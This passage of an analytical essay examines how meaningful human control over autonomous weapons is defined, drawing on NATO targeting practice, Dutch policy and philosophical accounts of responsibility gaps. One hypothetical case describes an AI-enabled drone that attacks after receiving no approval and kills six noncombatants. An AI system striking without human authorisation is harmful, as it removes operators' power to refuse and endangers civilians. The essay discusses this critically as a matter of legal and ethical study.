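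In practice, Horowitz and Scharre's account differs from Article 36's less than it first appears to. In the case of the four weather radars, both accounts could allow the operator to rely on a commander who knew the combined risk of a wrongful attack. If nobody had worked out that risk, the launch would be faulty under both, because the person who decided on it would have lacked sufficient information. The main difference is the level at which meaningful control is required. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether it belongs to the senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a particular attack, or the designers who make lawful use possible. Roff and Moyes insist on control over the particular attack.

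### Powers that stay with the operator

Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of ICRAC, give the operator a larger role. They want human control to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, ensure that somebody can be held responsible, and keep decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. To exercise this control, operators must be trained in the weapon's known and likely limits, including how an enemy's autonomous systems might disrupt it, and taught to resist automation bias. Designers must let them see what information the weapon is using, in a form humans can understand, and why it proposes a course of action. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini judged that deep neural networks mostly could not meet these conditions, and they considered weapons that did not meet them incompatible with meaningful control.

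Understanding is of little use to someone who has no power to act on it, so Amoroso and Tamburrini reserve certain decisions for humans. They do this with a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | Where they would permit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere, as the default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses | Anywhere, as the default |
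| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | Planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians, such as deserts |
| 4 | The weapon selects and attacks while a human can override it | Purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets |
| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless limits of time and space are so tight that every targeting decision is traceable to a human |

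States would have to agree on each exception to the default. Only weapons at levels 4 and 5 are autonomous under the UN definition, because at the other levels a human chooses or approves each target. The scheme would so confine autonomous weapons almost entirely to defence. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that even in defence a barrage can arrive too fast for anyone to follow. For such cases they suggest special rules and a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles.

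Article 36 argues mainly against the "wider loop", an approach it attributes to the Dutch government, in which commanders exercise control when they plan the mission. Article 36 accepts that this can work for targets that planners have already located. The approach helps much less when the weapon has to find its own targets, and Article 36 considers it deeply problematic among civilians, whom the state has a duty to protect but whose fate its agents can no longer influence.

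They use Brimstone, a British missile that could search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator, to illustrate the problem. The version that worked only in this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. These rules show that a major user of such weapons found planning-stage control insufficient for a real war, though the rules of one campaign do not settle what the law requires everywhere.

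### Does understanding have to be close to the attack?

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the wider loop because conditions change, which favours whoever has the most recent information. But recent information may be badly incomplete, as the aircrew's was at Kunduz, and after activating an autonomous weapon the user may see nothing more of the area. Changing conditions are therefore a reason to give the user everyone's knowledge before launch, but not a reason to trust whatever the user happens to see.

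People also need understanding in order to refuse. Kakko's person in the box had no grounds for refusing, but a simple rule could supply some. An operator ordered not to launch while a weather radar is transmitting in the area can obey without knowing why. But such rules cover only the situations someone foresaw. If heavy rain makes the munition misidentify weather radars as military ones, an operator who knows this can hold fire in heavy rain even without a rule about it. The operator also needs the time and authority to do so, and the crew of a missile-defence gun may have only seconds.

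The remaining argument is about who can be blamed for a wrongful attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that suspicion could fall on the commander, the people overseeing the weapon, its manufacturer, engineers and programmers, and those who reviewed its legality. Each could plead a limited role and say that the system was complex and its behaviour unpredictable. Horowitz and Scharre answer that everyone is responsible for their own actions, but that may still leave nobody answerable for the deaths.

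Making one informed person responsible would close the gap, but it could also produce a scapegoat. Article 36 accepts in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* that accountability is fair only if users can be meaningfully responsible for the effects of the systems they deploy. An armed force does not meet that condition if it gives an operator a weapon they cannot understand and then blames them for the result. Requiring an informed user therefore also requires the armed force to supply a weapon the user can understand and the facts about where it will be used.

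### "Functional understanding"

In its 2024 comments, Article 36 proposes a general requirement that users have "sufficient functional understanding" of the system and the context, and therefore of what will trigger the use of force. It does not ask for mastery, which would invite the objection that no operator can master a complex modern weapon. It treats training and testing as ways to achieve this understanding, and wants the understanding to concern concrete circumstances rather than abstract ones.

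This answers the objection only if somebody can describe the weapon's behaviour briefly and truthfully, and for some weapons perhaps nobody can. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement delivered to the GGE on 4 March, Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign against autonomous weapons, cautions that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that more complex systems could not be reliably tested this way. If testers cannot find out what a weapon will do, trainers have nothing dependable to teach. The campaign believes that many such systems could not be under meaningful human control. If so, militaries should give up those weapons rather than look for cleverer operators. Even with simpler equipment, training does not guarantee good judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the US Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as a tragic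 case of automation bias.

In a second statement on the same day, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called users' functional understanding "a key component of meaningful human control". It welcomed a paragraph of the draft UN text that recommends understandable interfaces, guidance and instructions, and training in what a weapon can and cannot do. It also wanted to keep another paragraph, in which the GGE on LAWS recommended training for both operators and "those in the responsible chain of command". The campaign did not ask states to choose between the two groups, and added only that the chain of command must always be human.

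By August, Stop Killer Robots' concern had shifted to the direction of the talks. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign still supported the draft as a basis for a treaty, but warned that the growing focus on legal compliance risked playing down the wider importance of human control.

On 1 September Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign, also backed the role of the chain of command. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the draft's provision for oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that "a human" can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations. That human could be a commander well above the operator. Roff and Moyes would agree only if the commander was judging the particular attack, not the wider military campaign.

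## A conventional air strike: knowledge spread across planners, commanders and crew

Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in law at VU University Amsterdam, examined a conventional air strike in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 blog post that gives her own views. In her example, an F-16 pilot is sent to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer by satellite to coordinates entered beforehand. People chose the target, so the weapon is not autonomous, but the pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment of it. Ekelhof uses the example to test an assumption common among people who want operators to understand their weapons, that operators already do and that autonomy threatens to change this. She concludes that most human control over the strike is exercised outside the cockpit.

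She spoke to more than 50 practitioners, took targeting courses, and observed exercises and wargames. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, which gave her access that few outsiders get. As a result, her account also stays close to how armed forces see their own work.

### How a compound becomes a target

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes six phases in which NATO forces plan and carry out a strike. The phases overlap, and staff go back to earlier ones as they learn more.

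Before any of this begins, NATO's member states decide to intervene, set political aims and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the aims into military tasks. People at this level know why a compound might be worth attacking, although Ekelhof warns that the political guidance is often vague. She quotes US Air Force doctrine on the danger of people getting absorbed in daily detail, forgetting the purpose and sliding into "blind target servicing".

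Most of the knowledge about the target comes from the next phase, target development. Analysts study how the enemy's forces and facilities depend on one another, and where an attack would have the intended effect. For an oil refinery this can take many months and require people who know refineries, because a bomb in the wrong place could start a fire that endangers the local population. Other staff check whether the intelligence is correct, whether the target still does what the analysts thought it did, and whether attacking it would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. Working groups review the target several times. At a final board with legal, political and military advisers, the commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends the decision until more intelligence arrives. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of all targeting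 work.

In a planned strike, the staff and the commander select the target long before take-off, and they can do so before anyone has chosen a weapon. This matters to Ekelhof because diplomats and campaigners usually treat "selecting a target" as something that either the operator or the weapon must do in the last moments before a strike.

Specialists then work out which weapons, and how many, would produce the desired effect, and estimate the harm to civilians. They may attach precautions to the estimate. For the compound, they expect little civilian harm as long as the attackers take those precautions. The commander uses the estimate to judge whether the harm would be excessive, gives final approval, and assigns the target to the air force along with any restrictions. Planners there go through similar steps in more detail before the pilot's briefing.

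### What the pilot takes on trust

The pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. The forecast for this night is thick cloud and heavy rain.

In the air, the pilot's main job is to reach the area from which the bombs can hit the compound. A pilot would normally use sensors to confirm the target's identity, but the weather prevents it. The pilot does not need to track the compound, because it cannot move. The staff have already dealt with the legal questions, and because they expect little civilian harm, commanders may let the pilot attack without calling for approval. When the aircraft is in range, a computer indicates the best moment for release and the pilot presses a switch, which aircrews call "pickling". The pilot does not control the bombs after release.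 Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report that the bombs hit the compound, but often not what damage they did.

| Phase | What reaches the pilot | What the pilot takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The task and its restrictions | That destroying the compound serves the campaign |
| Target development | A description and coordinates | That the intelligence is right and the compound is still a military objective |
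| Choice of weapon and estimate of harm | Recommended weapons, aim points and expected civilian harm | That the estimate rests on the right facts about people nearby |
| Assignment | An order to attack, sometimes with discretion over the release | That the commander has properly weighed harm against advantage |
| Execution | The forecast and cues from the aircraft's computer | That the equipment works and nothing has changed on the ground |
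| Assessment | Often only whether the bombs hit | That somebody else will find out whom the attack harmed |

Pilots can know even less in dynamic targeting, when forces attack targets that appear too late for the full planning process. A pilot on such a mission may take off with only the coordinates of an area to patrol and receive brief instructions in flight. According to the ICRC post, the pilot may not know what type of target it is or why it is being attacked.

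### Control distributed through the targeting process

The F-16 pilot looks uncomfortably like Kakko's person in a box, who presses a button when a machine proposes it. Ekelhof notes that one can call pressing a switch on a computer's cue an uninformed decision, or an informed one because the pilot has read about the target and expects a particular effect on it. She thinks this may be the wrong argument, and that people should ask how the military organisation can ensure control over the important targeting decisions, or why it cannot.

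She uses the term "distributed control", meaning that many people, and sometimes machines, exercise control at different points in the process. She objects that the usual idea of meaningful human control presupposes a single final decision at the trigger, when in practice several people make critical decisions at different times. The idea could still help to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, but only if people apply it to the whole process. Otherwise, she fears, states could adopt rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting and so weaken existing law. The abstract of her later journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, repeats that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what humans do.

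This view has much in its favour. No pilot could repeat months of analysis between a briefing and take-off. A series of reviews also gives lawyers, analysts and the commander separate chances to catch a mistake, help that an operator working alone lacks. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, examined recent combat experience and concluded that focusing narrowly on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons. It recommended a "safety net" of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. Ekelhof cites research on US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training. These findings are a good reason to add safeguards before the trigger pull, but not to remove the ones at the trigger.

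Calling the knowledge "distributed" also obscures how reliably the process brings it together before anyone fires. In the compound mission, the knowledge starts out scattered, but the targeting board puts it in front of one commander, and the package puts much of it in front of one pilot. The Kunduz mission had no reliable way of doing this, and the crew took off without the hospital's location even though several headquarters had it.

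### The Dutch "wider loop"

Two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on international law, made a similar argument three years before Ekelhof. Writers often classify autonomous weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" and selects the targets, "on the loop" and able to intervene, or "out of the loop" once the weapon is active. The two bodies' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) calls this the narrow loop and places it within a "wider loop", the entire targeting process, in which people set the objectives, choose the type of target and decide whether to use the weapon at all. They thought any assessment of meaningful human control should look at this wider loop.

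A narrower definition of autonomous weapons than the UN draft's covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over an area and attacks radars that meet its criteria. People can control such a weapon only before they activate it.

The Dutch bodies argued that the decisive moment moves from pulling the trigger to ordering deployment, and that the commander who gives this order must thoroughly understand the risks. Others may collect the information, but the commander has to know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensor data, whether its settings could allow it to attack the wrong objects, and in what conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. In the case of the four weather radars, a commander who did not know about the 5% error rate would not meet this requirement, even if the testers and the intelligence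 staff had done their jobs perfectly.

The AIV and its partner committee also expected the commander, and possibly the person who activates the weapon, to answer for the decision. They thought accountability would shift but not disappear, at least for the following decade. A commander who used a weapon in a kind of situation it was not developed for, or left it to badly trained operators, could be accepting a substantial risk of war crimes. They compared this with a 2004 ruling of the Ethiopia-Eritrea Claims Commission, which held Eritrea responsible for failing to take precautions in a bombing raid because it had used "utterly inexperienced" pilots. So even with conventional aircraft, whether a state has met its obligations can depend on the crew's competence.

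They relied on Roorda (2015), *NATO's Targeting Process*, for their account of the targeting process. Roorda concludes that in many situations forces could lawfully use weapons that select targets without direct human input, provided the state follows steps like NATO's and humans decide when and how to use the weapon given the circumstances at the time. The agreement among Roorda, Ekelhof and the Dutch committee is less independent than it looks, because Ekelhof attended the committee's meetings as an observer, and Roorda thanks both her and a committee member for comments.

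The Dutch government adopted the idea. In a reply to parliament published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, it said that people would consider the target, the weapon and possible civilian harm before any deployment, and would assess the effects afterwards. In the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, the green party GroenLinks objected that this was too little and that the Netherlands should insist on control at least "on the loop". The cabinet began its answer by distinguishing autonomous weapons, which it thought responsible users could keep under meaningful human control, from "fully autonomous" ones, which it rejected. But GroenLinks was worried about weapons that nobody could call back, and a human decision to launch such weapons does not make them recallable.

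By 2022, when the AIV published *Autonomous weapon systems*, the Dutch bodies had dropped the loop vocabulary, which had not helped to clarify the international talks. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also considers the loop helpful mainly for simpler, linear systems. The Dutch bodies now asked that the people who decide on a weapon's use have a "minimum cognitive understanding" of the relevant information and the context. They also wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment.

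They seem to have changed their minds on one point without saying so. Their 2022 report adopts the five-level scale of Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini, and treats level 5, at which people only set the weapon's goals beforehand, as unlawful because it lacks meaningful human control. In 2015, they meant the wider loop to make something very close to level 5 acceptable. The 2022 report, however, lists the Harpy among the systems that remain under a form of human control.

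### Developers, commanders and operators

Ekelhof begins with the decision to go to war. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, goes back further, to the people who build the weapon. She wrote a three-part series for the journal *International Law Studies* on developers, commanders and operators, and summarised it in 2025 in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Under what she calls "embedded human judgment", each of the three groups makes decisions that shape what the weapon does later, and no single actor bears all the responsibility. Australia bases its policy on a comparable idea, with controls at successive stages.

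Developers choose the machine-learning method, collect and clean the training data, and design the screen that operators will look at. These technical choices have legal consequences. If the training data do not represent the places where the weapon will be used, it may systematically misidentify targets. Trabucco argues that a state cannot properly review a weapon's legality without examining such choices, and that if lawyers become involved late, engineers will in effect have settled questions of law. Developers cannot know which war the weapon will be used in, or who will be living near its targets.

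Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can restrict it to an area, a period or certain types of target. They also oversee training, maintenance and updates. But they rarely know everything about how the weapon will perform, and no test programme covers everything an adaptable enemy might do. Trabucco thinks they need a thorough understanding of the risks, which experts can explain to them, but don't need to write code, any more than they need to know the physics of a bullet.

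Operators guide the weapon by authorising updates and adjustments, observe it, and stop it when something goes wrong. They see events as they happen, and nobody else can do this work for them. But the weapon may act faster than they can follow, or wait so long that their attention drifts. Automation bias also affects them, and a badly designed screen may hide the system's uncertainty. Trabucco concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved in the weapon's life cycle. She still calls them essential, and wants states to specify who makes which judgement and when.

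Others have reached similar conclusions. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* describes the operator as a "latecomer". A Hoover Institution essay says human control is greatest in political decisions and early research, and least when the weapon is used. Tim McFarland goes furthest in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control*, arguing that because people wrote the weapon's software, a weapon that follows it is carrying out a human decision process defined earlier.

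Software has human authors, as McFarland says, but influencing an attack is different from understanding it. A programmer who sets the threshold at which a munition treats a signal as hostile may affect every strike it makes and still know nothing about any of them. By McFarland's reasoning, the munition that destroys a civilian weather radar is under human control as long as its software runs as written, although McFarland adds that control is meaningful only if it ensures that the operation respects the commander's intent and the law. The claim that developers have the most control and operators the least may well be true of influence over the weapon's behaviour, but it is plainly false of knowledge about who is standing next to the target.

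A reader of McFarland's post asked how programmers could control a machine that keeps learning. McFarland answered that developers would have to limit in advance what it could learn, but conceded that nobody had fully settled how to do this or whether each significant new behaviour would need a fresh legal review.

### A drone that fires before its operator decides

In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Trabucco illustrated her argument with an imaginary case. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone attacks without having received approval or refusal, killing six noncombatants.

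Trabucco thinks it would be a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful human control. She also points to the designers and to the planner who brought the drone into this environment and authorised it to strike in remote areas.

She is surely right about where the trouble started. Somebody either decided that the drone would treat silence as permission or failed to prevent it. If the designers intended this, the request for authorisation was only a very short opportunity to object. If the drone was supposed to wait for an answer, the testers missed a serious fault. The planner could have ruled out strikes on vehicles about to enter a residential area. The designers, testers and planner would all have had more than fifteen seconds to act.

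The operator's understanding still matters in this case. If the designers had chosen the rule about silence and the operator had known it, the operator could have refused at once and kept thinking. An operator who believed that the drone would wait had good reason to take the full fifteen seconds. Explaining the rule in a training manual could therefore have saved six lives, provided that the drone obeyed a refusal.

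How the six people died is also unclear. If they were in the vehicle, they were misidentified, either through the drone or through the intelligence behind it. If they were beside the road, the area was less remote than the planner believed, or the estimate of civilian harm was wrong. The vehicle may also have reached the houses sooner than predicted. An investigator would have to question different people in each case, and would first need to know what each of them had been told to expect.

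Trabucco gives another example of how designers affect what operators understand. A screen might show a 95% probability that a target is an enemy, or stress the 5% probability that it is not and that a strike would kill civilians. Operators may respond differently to the same estimate, and she wonders whether someone has meaningful control if the wording can change the outcome. She also does not claim that human decisions at every stage necessarily add up to meaningful control. A military could have a responsible person at each stage and still send out the drone in her example.

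### Does common practice set a standard?

Ekelhof shows that armed forces let pilots rely on other people's knowledge, so operators today do not personally understand everything they attack. It would be odd to demand more of the operator of an autonomous weapon without giving a reason. But current practice also includes the failures at Kunduz, so describing it cannot establish that armed forces do enough.

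Ekelhof calls the process imperfect and prone to human error. Responsibility for critical decisions is spread among people from different nations, services and professions, who may not share a language. Military organisations are "stovepiped", meaning information moves up and down within a branch more easily than across to another. A Pentagon official told her that US regional commands run different computer systems and develop their own, often incompatible, tools for them. Each decision also limits what people later in the chain can do, and an analyst who mislabels a building passes the mistake to everyone who relies on the label.

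The planned strike on a compound is a favourable case because the staff have time to prepare. According to Ekelhof, NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the 1990s, in Libya in 2011, and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Forces then have to react to targets as they appear, with less analysis behind each attack. She notes that the pilot's part in keeping these dynamic strikes lawful may be very different. When there is less planning, more of the burden has to fall on whoever is closest to the attack.

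Ekelhof may also have fewer opponents than she suggests. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the early contributors to the idea of meaningful human control replies that the idea was never only about physical control of a weapon, and also covered the systems, processes and doctrines that people create to manage war. Article 36's 2013 list also mentioned the people responsible for planning the attack. The real disagreement is over what must be true when somebody launches the weapon. Ekelhof says little about how much the last person in the chain must know, because in her example the package has already supplied much of that knowledge.

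### A known compound and an unknown vehicle

That package describes one compound. Analysts have studied it, lawyers have discussed it, and someone has estimated who a bomb there might hurt. A pilot who trusts the staff is therefore trusting their assessment of a specific place.

The users of an autonomous weapon may have only a type of target, an area and a period. Staff then have no specific target on which to carry out most of the checks in target development. They cannot verify the intelligence on a vehicle that nobody has found yet, or count the people next to it. They would have to consider everything in the area that could trigger the weapon, and everyone who might be nearby.

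If a bomb can hurt people within 100 metres of where it lands, then for a strike on the compound the staff need to know who is inside a circle of about 0.03 square kilometres. The same warhead on a munition that searches a square with sides of ten kilometres could hurt people almost anywhere in those 100 square kilometres, roughly 3,200 times the area.

The staff can reduce this uncertainty if the possible targets stay in one place. The four weather radars are on the map, so planners could estimate the harm at each one or exclude it from the search. In open sea with no civilian shipping, the problem nearly disappears. But if the munition searches for vehicles along busy roads, nobody can prepare a package for each vehicle it might attack. The wider loop therefore offers real control in the first two situations, but on the roads many people may be involved without any of them knowing enough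 about the eventual strike.

### When the situation changes after planning

Even a fixed target can change, for example when insurgents move their command centre out of a hospital and local people return to it. Ekelhof says staff must therefore keep updating the intelligence on a target as long as it remains on the list.

Armed forces now prepare more targets in advance. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a study by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Israel uses AI-enabled databases to "bank" targets before a conflict and track thousands of them, while the United States manages its targeting through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Preparing more targets could prevent the shortages that Ekelhof describes, but it also leaves forces with far more database entries that can go out of date. RUSI adds that seamlessly connecting every sensor, decision-maker and weapon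 is still more a vision than a reality, so an analyst who learns that a building has changed hands may have no quick way to reach the crew on its way to bomb it.

The F-16 mission carries the same risk. If families took shelter in the compound after the last check, the pilot, flying above the clouds, would not see them and would release the bombs as planned. Only a message from someone who could see the ground could stop the strike. The example therefore supports relying on the organisation only while it keeps watching the target and can still contact the aircraft.

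An autonomous weapon may stay active for hours after its launch, and under the Dutch definition nobody could stop it. An operator who learned in that time that families had arrived could not call off the attack, however quickly the news came. The Dutch bodies accepted in 2015 that a longer interval between activation and attack calls for more restraint. They did not allow commanders to argue afterwards that such a change was unforeseeable.

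If the weapon can be stopped, its operator needs to know which changes matter. The F-16 pilot's package includes a weather forecast. The operator of the radar-hunting munition would need one too, along with the testers' warning about heavy rain.

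## Moral responsibility when no single person understands the whole system

Suppose the testers' warning about heavy rain stays in a file, and the radar-hunting munition destroys a weather station with two technicians inside. The testers had reported what they found, the intelligence staff had drawn an accurate map, and the commander and the operator had followed procedure. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the two deaths. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as the kind that avoids such gaps. Philosophers disagree about whether such control requires one person who understands the weapon, or whether several people can share both the understanding and the blame.

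### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to leave the house, because fear has stopped the process from responding to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because they chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

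Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate people from the effects. It must therefore also respond to the facts. If there were children at a target, the system would have to detect them and, if their presence gave the commander a reason to hold fire, change its behaviour accordingly.

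Good test results do not prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image-recognition software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Drawing on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they argue that we should ask what the system would do if the facts were different. A munition might similarly distinguish military from civilian radars by a signal feature that differs between them only in dry weather.

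Restricting where a weapon is used can help keep it under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that copes badly with pedestrians could still be under control on a road with separate lanes. Leaving the weather radars out of the munition's search area would have the same effect.

The reasons may be the operator's, but also those of designers, policy-makers or legislators, and they may be bad. To gain an advantage from an unlawful attack, a commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the weapon was under meaningful human control and that the commander was plainly culpable.

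The tracing condition concerns the people behind the system. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it because of an earlier decision to drink. Responsibility for what a weapon does can also lie with an earlier decision, and not necessarily the operator's. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must:

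- understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and the possible effects of using it;
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally, for instance by blaming them, because of what the system does and the role they hold.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that at least one person must both understand what the weapon can do and accept moral responsibility for its use. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept those decisions as theirs but, because of poor training, overestimate the weapon. They think this arguably creates a responsibility gap, even though nobody means any harm.

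### What "at least one person" allows

The tracing condition would apply to the four weather radars as follows:

| Who knows what | Tracing condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The testers know the error rate, the intelligence staff know the map, and nobody combines them | Fails | Nobody understands the effects of this use |
| The commander knows the combined risk and accepts responsibility, while the operator knows only the limits of the mission | Holds | One person has both kinds of understanding |
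| An engineer knows the risk but thinks it is the commander's concern, and the commander accepts responsibility but thinks the weapon never errs | Fails | Each of them has only one kind |
| The operator knows the risk and accepts responsibility, while the commander knows little | Holds | The person need not be senior |

The condition therefore allows an operator to be largely ignorant, which defenders of the organisational view would welcome. But an organisation cannot meet it by adding up fragments of knowledge that no member has put together, even if the organisation "understands" the risk in some collective sense.

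Taken literally, the condition is too easy to meet. An engineer who left the project ten years ago could satisfy it by understanding the weapon in general and feeling answerable for it, without knowing that anybody planned to use it near a weather station. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracing is meant not only to find someone to blame but also to ensure that the chain always includes people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and the engineer could not prevent any. This is a good reply, but the definition does not require anyone to have the power to prevent bad outcomes.

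The phrase "in a position to understand" creates a similar problem. It makes more sense if it means having the information, training and time to understand the weapon when making the decision. If it also covered a commander who could have asked for the test file but never did, that commander would meet the requirement even while believing the weapon to be harmless. That can't be the intention, because the poorly trained commanders in the paper's own example could presumably have asked for better training, so they would meet it too.

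It may be a lot to expect anyone to weigh everything that matters before using an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of what a general would have to consider, written by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor. It includes the weapon's effects and surroundings, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained.

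Roorda thought that procedures like NATO's could keep an autonomous weapon under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control can be far from the attack in both place and time, but object that a procedure can require a commander to make assessments that the commander is unable to make. A critic might answer that no general has ever understood a complex weapon well enough to make them. If that is true, then on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account the weapon is not under meaningful control, and the armed force should train its commanders better or use the weapon only in operations they can understand.

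Van den Hoven argues that before pilots rely on an automated system, they must check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, or have somebody check for them. A pilot who could have checked and did not may be responsible for a later collision, even if it was unavoidable by then. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult. As under command responsibility, a commander who never asked about the munition's errors is to blame. If the commander did ask but the manufacturer had made the answer impossible to obtain, much of the blame shifts to the manufacturer.

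### Umbrello: connecting planners with designers

Tracking and tracing deal with design, while Ekelhof's account of targeting deals with military operations. The philosopher Steven Umbrello argues that neither level is enough without the other. Planners need to know how a weapon responds to its surroundings to choose it sensibly, and engineers need to know the planners' aims, the rules of engagement and how much harm to civilians planners would consider excessive to make it respond properly. Umbrello therefore wants operations planners on the design team. A targeting officer on the munition's design team might have mentioned that there are civilian weather radars in most places where the air force expects to fight, and the engineers could have tested the munition against them in the rain.

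The two levels would also guide an investigation. If a strike kills civilians within the area and the limits on harm that planners had approved, investigators should start with the briefing and the people responsible for it. If the weapon exceeds those limits, they should examine its design history for whether its makers built it to respond to the planners' intentions.

Umbrello comes closest to treating the organisation itself as something that understands, calling the military a "supraindividual agent". He writes that a commander may have a kill switch and a live display and still not know why the weapon behaves as it does, while the designers, the military institution or even the state may know very well. But his proposed remedy works through individuals. The targeting officer tells an engineer something, the engineer runs a test, and a planner reads the result. If those conversations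 never take place, it is hard to see what the institution understands about the weapon.

He concludes that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic under these conditions, because military plans constrain the weapon as they constrain a soldier. He concedes that the argument is weaker for weapons that meet changing situations within their approved area, which he thinks will mostly be ground weapons. He suggests that any ban should distinguish between aerial, naval and ground weapons. That distinction seems wrong, because the radar-hunting munition flies but may attack radars that nobody has located, while a gun on the ground may guard an empty strip of land that its users know well.

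### Miller: responsibility that people hold jointly

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) holds that people can share responsibility for a result even when the knowledge behind it is divided among them. In his main example, an analyst studies drone footage of a man digging and concludes that the man is laying a bomb. An operator relies on this conclusion and fires. Neither would act without the other, and both have the same aim, to kill the man if and only if it is known that he is laying a bomb.

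When an analyst identifies a man and an operator fires the weapon that kills him, Miller calls the killing a joint action. Each person is individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible with the other for the death. Collective responsibility is therefore a relation between individuals, and no group mind bears the blame for them. Neither person can use the other's part in the death as an excuse, because sharing responsibility does not remove it.

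On this account, the operator does not have to understand everything the analyst understands. In a real unit, a commander accepts the analyst's finding and orders the operator to fire. The analyst owes the commander an independent judgement and must resist relying too much on the software's suggestions. The operator still chooses whether to fire, and ought to refuse if the strike would be unlawful.

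This works best for people who know they are acting together. The testers of the munition may have finished their work years before the war. They didn't share the commander's aim of destroying particular radars, and nobody at the launch was relying on them the way the operator relies on the analyst. Miller does say that designers and manufacturers who knew a weapon was unpredictable share responsibility for its bad outcomes, but it is hard to find a joint action in his sense between people who have never heard of each other.

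His answer lies in the design of institutions. People acquire moral duties by taking on a role, as a soldier does by enlisting, so an institution can close a responsibility gap by creating a role with the missing duty. An armed force could appoint an officer to compare the test results with the map before every launch. If the weather station were then destroyed because the officer had not done so, there would be a person who had failed in a duty. Miller also wants institutions to:

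- choose morally responsible people and train them to use the weapon competently;
- design the roles and the equipment so that these people can exercise moral judgement;
- give them enough time and information to override the weapon, where this is practicable.

Miller considers weapons that nobody can override after activation morally unacceptable. He thinks armed forces should prefer a weapon that waits for human approval to one that attacks unless a human objects, provided the first would do the job. The hard cases are those in which people are too slow. If many enemy aircraft attack at once, nobody can judge each target, but somebody can decide whether to activate the weapon and can stop it later. Miller thinks this may be acceptable where there are no civilians. He is more troubled by a single attacker near civilians, when someone could override the weapon but has no time to make an informed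 judgement about whether to do so. Without the weapon, the attacker might kill many people. Miller calls this an acute dilemma and allows that using the weapon could be justified. The commanders who jointly decided to deploy it would then be responsible for what followed. They could fairly be blamed for a bad decision to deploy it, but hardly for misjudging a target that no human had time to judge.

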